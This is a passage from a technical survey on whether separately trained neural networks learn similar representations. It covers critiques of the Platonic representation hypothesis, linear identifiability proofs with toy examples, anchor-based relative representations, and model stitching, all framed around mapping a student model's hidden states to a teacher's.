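Results within one modality are more relevant when the student and teacher are both language models. OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B were among the same-modality pairs whose overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large pools. In another test, Koepke and colleagues gave language models detailed captions of images from the same category, such as one breed of dog, and compared how the models ranked the distances between captions. The rank correlations between six language models, across families, were 0.94 to 0.98.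 Vision and language models agreed much less, and making the captions longer stopped helping between 100 and 250 words. Most of the collapse therefore concerns matching vision models to language models, which is harder than matching one language model to another.

### Structure without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues against the Aristotelian conclusion because it comes from comparing two measures that differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. When CKA loses its trend, we can't tell which difference is responsible.

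They therefore needed a global score that ignores distances, and based one on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all $n$ inputs into one network. Each tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Tree overlap was above chance for all 204 model pairs and generally grew with capability, even after calibration. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

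You and colleagues then made both scores sensitive to distance. Each shared link or neighbour counted with the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X - \log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are the two models' distances for that pair of inputs, brought to a common scale, and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. At $\tau = 0.1$, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its value and tree overlap 35%. At $\tau = 0.01$, both kept less than 6%. Some decline is automatic, as they acknowledge, so the better evidence is that the growth with capability also flattened. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

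The percentages overstate the mismatch in distances. At $\tau = 0.1$, a pair of inputs whose distances differ by 10% gets a weight of 0.39, so a 10% mismatch across all pairs would produce about the same drop to 39%. But even a 10% mismatch may matter, because most distances in a space with many dimensions can be fairly similar, and a 10% error may be enough to change which inputs are neighbours.

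### The reply of October 2026

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree largely because they test criteria of different strength. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every input's neighbours and on the spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse, and neither the neighbours nor the tree determines the other, so the same two models can pass one test and fail another. The idealised learners in the 2024 paper agree on all distances, but the evidence for the hypothesis is agreement on neighbours, which is a much weaker criterion.

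They attribute the collapse in large pools at least partly to the finer scale, as Koepke and colleagues do, so this is hardly a rebuttal. But a finer scale need not cause a collapse. When Shi and colleagues enlarged an evaluation set from 256 to 16,384 images, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Copies of one small language model, Pythia-410M, trained from different random starts, lost almost none of their overlap. The collapse therefore reflects a real disagreement between vision and language models about fine detail.

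Their objection to the spanning tree is stronger. Such a tree must contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models. Tree overlap is therefore mostly nearest-neighbour overlap, so the correlation of 0.968 is unsurprising. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but it is unresolved whether they match more often in larger models.

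On calibration, Shi and colleagues tested their warning that the threshold for a best-of-many score can outgrow the score itself. They measured the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with each vision model:

| Language-model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
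| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the score grew faster than the threshold and the trend persisted, although Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop. When they compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that whether models converge globally remains an open question.

"Open" seems right, and it should probably apply to more than CKA. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, so even a perfect ordering by size could easily be luck. The trends also depend heavily on preprocessing. For the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, Shi and colleagues found trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap when they followed the 2024 recipe, which clips extreme coordinates, but −1.00 and −0.92 without clipping. A trend that changes sign without clipping is weak support for any of these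 hypotheses.

Most of the difference between vision and language models lies in which inputs they place closer together. If both ordered all distances the same way and one only stretched long distances more, an order-preserving curve would account for the discrepancy. Shi and colleagues fitted the best such curve for 136 pairs of models, and it typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line.

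### Untrained models

All of these studies compare trained models with each other or with chance. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) instead used the same language models with random weights as a baseline. They ran 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness through 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and compared the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. Overlap among the five nearest neighbours was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data statistics.

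The CKA figures are hard to interpret on their own. By the formula in the previous section, two unrelated sets of evenly spread noise, with 800 inputs and a width of 4,096, would have a CKA of about 0.84. Real hidden states have a lower chance level, but it may well differ between trained and untrained models. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem. Its chance level here is about 0.006, so the overlap between untrained models shows that they represent some of the same prompts as similar.

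The agreement between untrained transformers probably comes from the wording of the prompts. Even with random weights, a transformer mixes the tokens of a prompt together, so two prompts with many tokens in common will tend to get similar hidden states in almost any such network. This agreement is of no use to a student, because an untrained network can't predict text. But it means that two models that had learned nothing would pass the shuffle test, which shows only that models agree more than chance. To show that models have *learned* similar representations, one would also want their agreement to exceed that of untrained models.

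Whether trained models are more alike than untrained ones depends on the layer. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 between trained models at middle layers, above the untrained average. They also split each model at the layer where a simple classifier can first tell whether the model will answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Because similarity varies so widely across layers, I would not use the average of 0.612 to claim that training makes models less alike in general. That average also doesn't directly contradict the 2024 hypothesis, which concerns what happens as trained models become more capable. Similarity could fall early in training, as models stop merely reflecting the wording, and rise again later.

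### The convergence a linear map needs

Full platonic convergence would be more than enough to make the map easy to fit, because if the distances between inputs are the same in both models, only a rotation is left to find. Shared neighbourhoods are not enough, as the previous section showed. A linear map works only if each of the student's coordinates is a fixed weighted sum of the teacher's coordinates, with the same weights for every input, including inputs not used for fitting.

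A linear map can convert one network's hidden states into another's even when every similarity score in the dispute is low. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, toy networks that compress an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size passed their tests for shared neighbours, equal distances or high CKA. Yet with enough data, the runs reliably learned nearly the same subspace, so a linear map could convert one run's hidden states into the other's with little error. Adding a mild penalty on large weights made the runs pass the other tests too. Larger networks did not follow the theory as closely.

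Most of the argument is about whether representations match more closely as models become more capable, but what matters more here is how closely a particular teacher and student match. Both would be language models, which is the easier case, but their representations would have to match on single tokens and on faint directions that affect the next word. The studies above mostly averaged over captions.

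The attribute model of Bangachev and colleagues suggests that a map might fail when the ratio between the teacher's and student's weights on an attribute changes from one sentence to the next, because no single matrix can correct for that. A matrix can correct for a constant ratio, such as the teacher always giving "outdoors" twice the weight that the student does, provided the teacher's attributes are separate enough to read out.

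## When theory guarantees a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two language models of the same width always give exactly the same probabilities, and their outputs are varied enough, then one model's final hidden states are an invertible matrix times the other's. Each line of the short proof depends on a premise that a student and a closed teacher may not satisfy.

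### The proof

Let $f(x)$ be the final hidden state for a text $x$, after the last normalisation. Let $g(y)$ be the output vector of token $y$, meaning the $d$ weights that the output head holds for that token. The model's probabilities are

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_k e^{f(x)\cdot g(k)}.$$

GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers have this form. We suppose that a second model, with its own $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities as the first for every text and every token.

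1. Take logarithms of both models' probabilities and set them equal: $f(x)\cdot g(y) - \log Z(x) = f'(x)\cdot g'(y) - \log Z'(x)$.
2. Choose a reference token $y_0$ and subtract its equation from that of $y$. $Z(x)$ is the same for all tokens, so it cancels:
$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big).$$
Each side is the log of how much likelier $y$ is than $y_0$.
3. Repeat this for $d$ different tokens. Put the $d$ differences between output vectors into a matrix $L$, one per column, and do the same for $L'$. The equations become $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, with hidden states written as columns.
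4. If $L$ is invertible, $f(x) = A f'(x)$ with $A = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top$. The matrix $A$ depends only on output vectors, so it is the same for every text.
5. If the first model's hidden states span all $d$ dimensions, $A$ must be invertible too, because a matrix of lower rank could not produce them.

The diversity condition requires that the hidden states and the differences between output vectors each span all $d$ dimensions. Meeting it requires at least $d+1$ tokens.

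Here are two toy models with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector of "mat" | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Output vector of "sofa" | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Output vector of "rug" | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Hidden state for "The cat sat on the" | (−2, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Hidden state for "The dog slept on the" | (1, −1) | (0.5, −1.5) |

For the cat, the logits of "mat", "sofa" and "rug" are 0, −2 and −1 in Model 1, and −1, −3 and −2 in Model 2. Softmax ignores a constant difference, so both models give 67%, 9% and 24%. For the dog, both give 24%, 67% and 9%. With "mat" as the reference, $L$ is the identity matrix, and the differences in Model 2 are (2, 0) and (1, 1), so

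$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying Model 2's hidden states by $A$ gives (−2, −1) and (1, −1), as it should.

The two hidden states are 3 apart in Model 1 but about 2.1 apart in Model 2. Even models that behave identically can therefore score low on CKA or neighbour overlap.

### Which premises hold for a closed teacher

The proof does not depend on how either network computes its hidden states. The two networks can therefore differ in architecture and number of layers, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, and the guarantee can apply even when the teacher's architecture is unknown. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, seem to misread the guarantee when they describe it as limited to models with matching architectures.

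Language models should also meet the diversity condition easily. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has a width of only 768. Roeder and colleagues argue that output vectors initialized at random have essentially no chance of failing it.

Equal width is a more serious obstacle. In the toy example, suppose the output vector of "rug" in Model 1 were (2, 0). All the differences would then lie along the first coordinate, so the second coordinate of the hidden state would not affect the probabilities. It could be random noise, and no map from Model 2 could be expected to recover it.

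Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, generalised the theorem to cover such cases and models of different widths. They define a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions that affect its probabilities. Two models with equal probabilities must have the same effective complexity, and an invertible linear map connects the parts of their hidden states that affect those probabilities. The other parts can differ in any way, even nonlinearly.

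If a teacher meets the diversity condition, a narrower student can't match its probabilities on every text, however long the student trains. Such a teacher with width 4,096 has an effective complexity of 4,096, but a student of width 1,024 can have at most 1,024. A student wider than the teacher could match it exactly, and a linear map would then recover the teacher's full hidden state from the student's.

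The premise of equal probabilities doesn't make sense if the two models' vocabularies differ. One model may assign a probability to "carburettor" as a single token while the other builds the word from three pieces. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of the theorem holds for the tokens that two models share, but have not proved it. Gorbett and Jana offer some indirect evidence that vocabulary matters. They fitted affine maps between the final hidden states of 34 pairs of language models and used them to generate text from one model through the other's output head. The quality of the text correlated at 0.898 with the share of tokens that matched exactly. This doesn't test the conjecture, because different tokenizers also make it harder to pair the hidden states correctly.

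The theorem's least realistic premise is that the two models assign exactly equal probabilities. They would do so if both found the best possible solution on the same data and could represent the true distribution of text. Marconato and colleagues doubt that models can represent this distribution, because a fixed width limits what a model can express and softmax gives some probability to every sequence, including those that never occur. A closed teacher was probably also trained on different data from the student. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only if *nearly* equal probabilities imply a nearly linear relation.

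### Why nearly equal is not enough

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models' distributions can be close in KL divergence, the usual distillation loss, without their representations being similar.

Their construction works by swapping output vectors. A small version has four tokens, "east", "north", "west" and "south", and four texts, each of which calls for one of them:

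1. In Model 1, the output vectors point in the four compass directions and have length $\rho$. The hidden state for each text has length 1 and points the same way as the correct token, so the text that calls for "west" sits at (−1, 0).
2. Model 2 is a copy in which "west" and "south" have traded places. Both the output vectors and the hidden states move, so the "west" text now sits at (0, −1), still exactly aligned with its token.
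3. Every text gives its correct token a logit of $\rho$, the opposite token $-\rho$ and the other two 0. The models disagree only about which wrong token is the opposite one.
4. As $\rho$ grows, the probability of all the wrong tokens shrinks towards zero, and so does the KL divergence. It is about 0.13 at $\rho = 3$ and 0.0005 at $\rho = 10$.

The hidden states do not depend on $\rho$, so changing $\rho$ never brings them closer to a linear relation. A linear map that leaves "east" and "north" in place must leave everything in place, including "west" and "south". The best affine map explains only half the variance, however small the KL divergence becomes.

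In Nielsen and colleagues' own, more extreme example, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001. By the same argument, two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss even when no linear map connects their hidden states.

They also looked for this in trained networks, using image classifiers of width two. The truck cluster lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55, although the two test losses were almost the same. But the KL divergence between these models was about 1.1, so they were not nearly equal in the sense of the proof. A width of two also forces the clusters into a ring, where their order matters much more than it would with thousands of dimensions.

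Other experiments are more encouraging. Roeder and colleagues found that networks trained separately on images became more linearly similar as model size and the amount of data increased. In Nielsen and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, wider networks also learned closer distributions and more similar hidden states. The counterexample shows that a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations, but not that ordinary training tends to produce dissimilar ones. Language models may also be less prone to this problem than classifiers, because many texts have several plausible next tokens, so the models must agree on more than one probability.

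### A distance that does carry over

KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so it nearly ignores the unlikely tokens, and in the compass example these are the only ones on which the models differ. In log-probabilities, a fall from one in a thousand to one in a million counts as much as a fall from certainty to one in a thousand. Nielsen and colleagues therefore built a distance out of log-probabilities in 2025. Its main term is

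$$\max_y \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]},$$

where $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation, across texts, of $\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y_0\mid x)$. The full distance takes the maximum of this and several similar terms, including one that swaps the roles of texts and tokens. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the hidden states, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most $2d\varepsilon$. At a width of 4,096, this tells us nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0001. Even the image classifiers of width two were too far apart for the bound to say anything.

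The 2026 paper uses a simpler distance, the average squared difference between the two models' logits $u$ and $u'$, after centring each set of logits at zero:

$$\Delta^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2.$$

In the compass example, $\Delta^2 = 2\rho^2$, which grows as the KL divergence shrinks. For two models of width $d$, the mean canonical correlation is at least

$$1 - \frac{\Delta^2}{d\,\mu},$$

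where $\mu$ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the $d$ directions in which they vary. If some direction is very faint, $\mu$ is tiny and the logits must match very closely before the guarantee means much.

If neither model ever gives a token a probability below some $\tau$, then $\Delta^2$ is at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues agree that this bound is too weak to be useful, and show that its dependence on $\tau$ can hardly be improved.

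They then tested the difference in distillation. The teacher was an image classifier of width 10 that recognised 33 kinds of bird, and its hidden states also encoded attributes such as the colour of the crest. They trained some students with KL divergence and others to match the teacher's logits:

| | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
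| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained with KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Students trained on logits | 0.92 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.99 |

The KL student named the birds slightly better than its teacher did, but a linear readout of attributes from its hidden states scored little above the 0.03 expected from guessing. Good performance on the task therefore did not require the teacher's hidden states. The comparison between losses is harder to interpret, because the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the KL student, so part of their advantage may come from easier optimisation. Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models, and they warn that matching the logits of very unlikely tokens could teach a student noise.

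### Earlier layers and unfinished students

The theorem covers only the final hidden state, because the output head acts on it linearly. An earlier hidden state passes through nonlinear layers first, and these could undo a nonlinear distortion just as the output head can undo multiplication by a matrix. Consistent with this, Roeder and colleagues and Gorbett and Jana both found the closest linear match near the end of the network.

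*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to earlier layers, provided that the remaining layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+\ell$. Two training runs with identical outputs then have hidden states that match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2\ell+\ell^2}$. This error grows quickly, since the square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for a distortion of 10%.

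Nelson and colleagues say the condition is hard to test. Language models probably violate it by a wide margin, because a middle layer can hold information that barely affects the next token. The later layers must shrink differences in that information almost to nothing. The result also concerns repeated training runs of one model, so it wouldn't directly cover a student and a teacher with different architectures.

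Even at the final layer, the theorem is of limited help for training a student, because it assumes that the two models' predictions already match. An untrained student predicts tokens almost at random, so the theorem does not guarantee a linear map from it to the teacher. The guarantee applies only once the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, which is too late for the map to reduce the compute needed for training.

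## Relative representations: describing inputs by their similarity to shared anchors

The theorem in the previous section covers only models whose predictions already agree. Experimenters can still check whether other models arrange their inputs alike, and one well-known method does this without fitting a map between the models. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) replaced each hidden state with a list of its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Two models that agree on those similarities produce the same list, even if they use different coordinates.

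### From coordinates to similarities

The method has four steps:

1. Choose $K$ anchors, such as 300 sentences, and keep them in a fixed order.
2. Run the anchors through both models. Each model now has its own vectors $a_1, \dots, a_K$ for the same sentences.
3. Run a new input through one of the models and compute the cosine of the angle between its hidden state $x$ and each of that model's anchor vectors.
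4. Use the list of cosines in place of $x$:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x,a_1), \dots, \cos(x,a_K)\big), \qquad \cos(x,a) = \frac{x\cdot a}{\|x\|\,\|a\|}.$$

As with CKA, rotation and uniform rescaling don't change the cosines, because rotation preserves dot products and lengths, and the scale factor cancels in the fraction. The models' widths can also differ, because the list has $K$ entries in every model. With 300 anchors, an input becomes a list of 300 numbers for both a teacher of width 4,096 and a student of width 1,024.

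Take the hidden state $x = (1, 0)$ and two anchors, and apply the same change to all three vectors:

| Change | $x$ | Anchors | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6) |
| Turn by 90 degrees and double | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) and (−1.6, 1.2) | (0, 0.6) |
| Stretch the first axis threefold | (3, 0) | (0, 1) and (1.8, 0.8) | (0, 0.91) |
| Shift by (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) and (1.6, 1.8) | (0.8, 0.93) |

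An input's cosine similarities to the anchors stay the same if all the vectors are rotated or doubled in length, but can change if the vectors are stretched along one direction or shifted. Moschella and colleagues rely on normalisation layers to keep a model's vectors centred around zero, which would rule out shifts. It is doubtful that these layers do so in language models, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates, and the average vector over many inputs can still be far from zero. Subtracting that average before computing the cosines is an easy fix, which later versions of the method include.

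### The 2022 experiments

Moschella and colleagues tested the method mainly by stitching, which means feeding one network's vectors into the later part of another. They trained a classifier on descriptions from one encoder (a network that turns inputs into vectors), then gave it descriptions from a different encoder without further training. The encoders were small by today's standards, and most were pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa.

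In one test, the classifier learned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in English. It then received reviews in other languages, each encoded by a RoBERTa model for that language. The anchors were 768 Wikipedia sentences that existed in all four languages. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy that runs up to 100:

| Encoder | Raw coordinates | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| English (the classifier's own) | 91.5 | 90.5 |
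| Spanish | 43.7 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 66.3 |

Guessing would score about 50 on this task, so the classifier did no better than chance with another model's raw coordinates, but moderately better with descriptions based on similarity to the anchors. The anchors were translations of one another and had little to do with product reviews, which makes the result more impressive. For four English encoders of different kinds, the score on a question-classification test was 76 with stitching and 88 without.

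Scores fell further on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, a classifier trained on descriptions from the network RexNet scored 73 on RexNet's own descriptions and 37 to 44 on those from other encoders. Moschella and colleagues suspected a shortage of anchors, since RexNet was the only encoder with more coordinates than there were anchors. That can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier trained on descriptions from a vision transformer, which had no such shortage, fell from 79 to 45–48 on descriptions from two other vision transformers.

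They also stitched autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, using 500 anchors for 500 coordinates. The paper reports that describing images by their similarity to anchors reduced the stitched networks' error by up to two orders of magnitude compared with raw coordinates, but its figures show a reduction by a factor of 5 to 35. Averaged over four datasets, the error was still about three times that of the unstitched networks.

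### A direct map from the same anchors

A classifier can use these descriptions only if someone has trained it on them. The later layers of an existing language model expect that model's own coordinates, so a list of cosines is useless to them. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, therefore used the anchors to estimate a map straight from one model's coordinates to the other's:

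1. Pad the narrower model's vectors with zeros until the widths match.
2. Standardise each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, using the anchors to compute both.
3. Put the anchors' vectors in two tables, $A_X$ and $A_Y$, and find the best rotation or reflection, as for the Procrustes distance. It is $Q = UV^\top$, where $A_X^\top A_Y = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition.
4. Multiply each new vector by $Q$, then undo the standardisation with the second model's means and variances.

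None of this needs a training loop. Maiorca and colleagues compared it with a general linear map fitted by least squares and an affine map fitted by gradient descent. The table shows the average accuracy over many pairs of encoders and classifiers:

| Dataset | Own encoder | Descriptions | Rotation | Least squares | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
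| TREC (questions) | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia (text) | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The direct maps clearly outperformed relative representations. The size of the gap depends partly on the set-up, since relative representations had scored 76 out of 100 on TREC in 2022, in a test with fewer encoders.

Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the encoders differ mostly by a rotation, but I think the evidence is weaker than it looks. Every rotation is also an affine map, so the best affine map must fit the anchors at least as well as the best rotation does. The rotation can do better on new inputs only because the more flexible maps overfit, which was likely here because there were about as many anchors as coordinates. Standardising had also already removed some of the uneven stretching. The result still shows that a rotation is a good choice when anchors are scarce. A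 later section covers how many pairs the more flexible maps need.

### Converting a description back into coordinates

There is also a way to keep the descriptions and still use an existing classifier. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, turn a description back into coordinates with the anchors of the receiving model. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the description is $r = xA_X^\top$, and the conversion is

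$$y = r\,(A_Y^\top)^{-1}.$$

In the example above, the description is (0, 0.6) and the turned anchors, at length 1, are (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The only vector whose dot products with these anchors are 0 and 0.6 is (0, 1), which points in the same direction as the turned $x$. The turned $x$ had length 2, but cosines discard length, so the method has to use the anchors' typical length instead. That is often harmless, because the length of the input has little effect on many classifiers. But text encoders seem to store some information in vector length. In the 2023 experiments, scaling all vectors to length 1 instead of standardising them lowered the accuracy of the least-squares map on TREC from 0.74 to 0.44.

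The inverse also magnifies errors when anchors point in similar directions. For example, the anchors (1, 0) and (0.999, 0.045) are less than three degrees apart, so an error of 0.01 in the second cosine moves the reconstructed vector by about 0.22. Maiorca and colleagues dealt with this by discarding anchors that were too similar and averaging the results from several pruned sets. The best scores came from a few well-separated anchors rather than many. Average accuracy fell from 0.82 without stitching to 0.62 with it on CIFAR-100, and from 0.87 to 0.73 on TREC.

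When Maiorca and colleagues converted Spanish, French and Japanese sentence vectors into the coordinates of an English encoder, the converted vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 with the vectors of the English translations. But pairs of different English sentences already had an average cosine of 0.93 in that encoder, so 0.97 is weak evidence that the conversion kept each sentence's meaning. The 0.93 also suggests that a text encoder's vectors can be far from centred.

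### Few anchors and stretched directions

Descriptions lose information when the anchors do not span all the directions in which hidden states vary. In three dimensions, the anchors (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) give (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) the same description, because both anchors have a third coordinate of zero. At a width of 4,096, it takes about 4,096 linearly independent anchors to rule out such collisions. Fewer can be enough in practice if most of the variation lies in fewer directions. Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy with frozen image encoders kept rising as they added anchors.

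The choice of anchors mattered less than their number. In a comparison of two sets of English word vectors, random anchors did about as well as anchors deliberately spread out. In one direction of the comparison, using frequent words as anchors lowered the score, which measures how highly the correct word ranked, from 0.94 to 0.84.

Stretching some coordinates more than others changes the cosines themselves, so adding anchors doesn't help. In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before taking cosines. If one model's first coordinate is three times as large as the other's, so is its standard deviation, and the factor cancels. They prove that the resulting description stays the same when the coordinates are shifted, reordered or stretched by any amount along the axes.

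The method of García-Castellanos and colleagues no longer ignores rotations exactly. They argue in its defence that, in high dimensions, a rotation acts on a random vector almost like a reordering of its coordinates. But they acknowledge that the reordering differs from vector to vector, and a cosine compares two vectors, so this defence seems weak to me. Their method suits the units inside a feed-forward network, where the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. It suits the residual stream less well, because rotations are the changes one most needs to ignore there.

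### Learned anchors and whitened inner products

Whitening handles rotation and stretching together. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace the cosine with

$$s(x,a) = (x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu),$$

where the vectors are columns, $\mu$ is the model's average vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of its coordinates. If another model's vectors are $Mx + c$ for some invertible matrix $M$, its average is $M\mu + c$ and its covariance is $M\Sigma M^\top$. Substituting these gives

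$$(x-\mu)^\top M^\top (M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1} M (a-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu),$$

so the score ignores every invertible affine map. Suppose that $\mu$ is zero and $\Sigma$ the identity in the earlier example. Stretching the first axis threefold makes its variance 9, and the score for the second anchor is $3 \times 1.8 / 9 = 0.6$, the same as before.

Like canonical correlation analysis, this gives faint, noisy directions too much weight. Svendsen and colleagues reduce the problem by mixing 15% of an evenly spread covariance into $\Sigma$, so the invariance is only approximate.

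Anchors can also be learned, each as a weighted average of many inputs' vectors, with the same weights in every model. If an affine map relates two models' vectors, it also maps each anchor in one model to the corresponding anchor in the other. Averaging also cancels some of the noise in individual inputs. Training adjusts the weights so that the anchors cover the data, differ from one another and, in one version, give matching descriptions across several models.

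With 300 anchors, the gains over random anchors and cosines were large:

- **Images.** A vision transformer's classifier scored 78 instead of 53 on RexNet's images. RexNet's own classifier scored 82.
- **Reviews.** A classifier trained on English reviews scored 92 instead of 69 on French ones. The French encoder's own classifier scored 94.
- **Language models.** Svendsen and colleagues took last-token hidden states from two sizes of GPT-2, TinyLlama and a small Gemma model, with widths from 768 to 2,048. They used one model's description of a sentence to search for the same sentence among another model's descriptions. The correct sentence came first 82–96% of the time. With random anchors and cosines, it usually came first less than 2% of the time.

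The language-model result is the most relevant to aligning a student to a teacher, but its 3,300 sentences came from templates, so they probably vary in far fewer ways than ordinary text. Finding the right sentence is also easier than reproducing its hidden state accurately enough to predict the next token.

Both changes seem necessary. In tests on images, learned anchors made little difference with cosines, and whitening with random anchors was often less accurate than plain cosines. The tests did not include cosines with only the mean subtracted, so it is unclear how much of the gain that simple fix would have produced.

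The method also uses more data than the figure of 300 anchors suggests. Each anchor averages many inputs, so the experimenters needed vectors for all of those inputs from every model, including the one they held out for testing. Performance levelled off at around 5,000 to 10,000 inputs, while the random-anchor baseline used only 300. Svendsen and colleagues did not compare their method with a direct linear map fitted to the same thousands of pairs, which would be a more useful comparison for someone who wants to convert one model's hidden states into another's.

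Kim, Hong and Park (2026), in *ReLATE*, drop the requirement that anchors come from inputs. They connect a frozen image encoder to a frozen text encoder by giving each its own set of trainable anchor vectors, which they adjust until matching images and captions get similar descriptions. This beat the other methods they tested on 13 benchmarks. But taking the cosines of a vector with $K$ trainable anchors amounts to scaling the vector to length 1 and multiplying it by a trainable matrix with $K$ columns. The anchors are therefore the weights of a small projector, and the method loses the original advantage of having nothing to fit.

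### What the teacher has to supply

The basic method requires the teacher's vectors for the anchors and for every input to be described, all from the same layer, but not the teacher's weights, depth or architecture. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) emphasises that each model's descriptions depend only on its own vectors. One set of anchors can therefore serve any number of models, whereas direct maps need a separate fit for each pair, although this saves very little work when there is only one teacher and one student.

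An outsider could use the descriptions as a training target, rewarding the student when its cosines to the anchors match the teacher's. Moschella and colleagues suggested something similar after training about 2,000 small networks on a citation graph. As a network trained, the similarity between its descriptions and those of a good reference network correlated with its accuracy at 0.955 on average. But this doesn't show that raising the similarity would raise the accuracy. CKA ignores rotations just as the descriptions do, and Han's language model still predicted text very badly with a nearly perfect CKA.

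Most of these experiments also used one vector per word, image or passage rather than one per token. Maiorca's thesis gives no formal conditions for two models to match well enough, and says that one can't predict whether a given pair will. With a closed teacher, the only way to find out would be to collect its vectors and test them.

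## Model stitching and what a successful stitch proves

A map between two models' hidden states always leaves some error, and we can't tell from its size whether it matters. Model stitching, which Moschella and colleagues used to test relative representations, addresses this by checking whether the second network still works on the converted hidden states. Nearly all the experiments in this section use image classifiers, for which researchers developed the method and raised most of the objections to it.

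### The procedure

The experimenter freezes two trained networks, so that none of their weights can change. The sender $S$ supplies its layers up to layer $i$, and the receiver $R$ supplies its layers after layer $j$. A trainable stitching layer $T$ sits between them, so the stitched network computes

$$F(x) = R_{>j}\big(T(S_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

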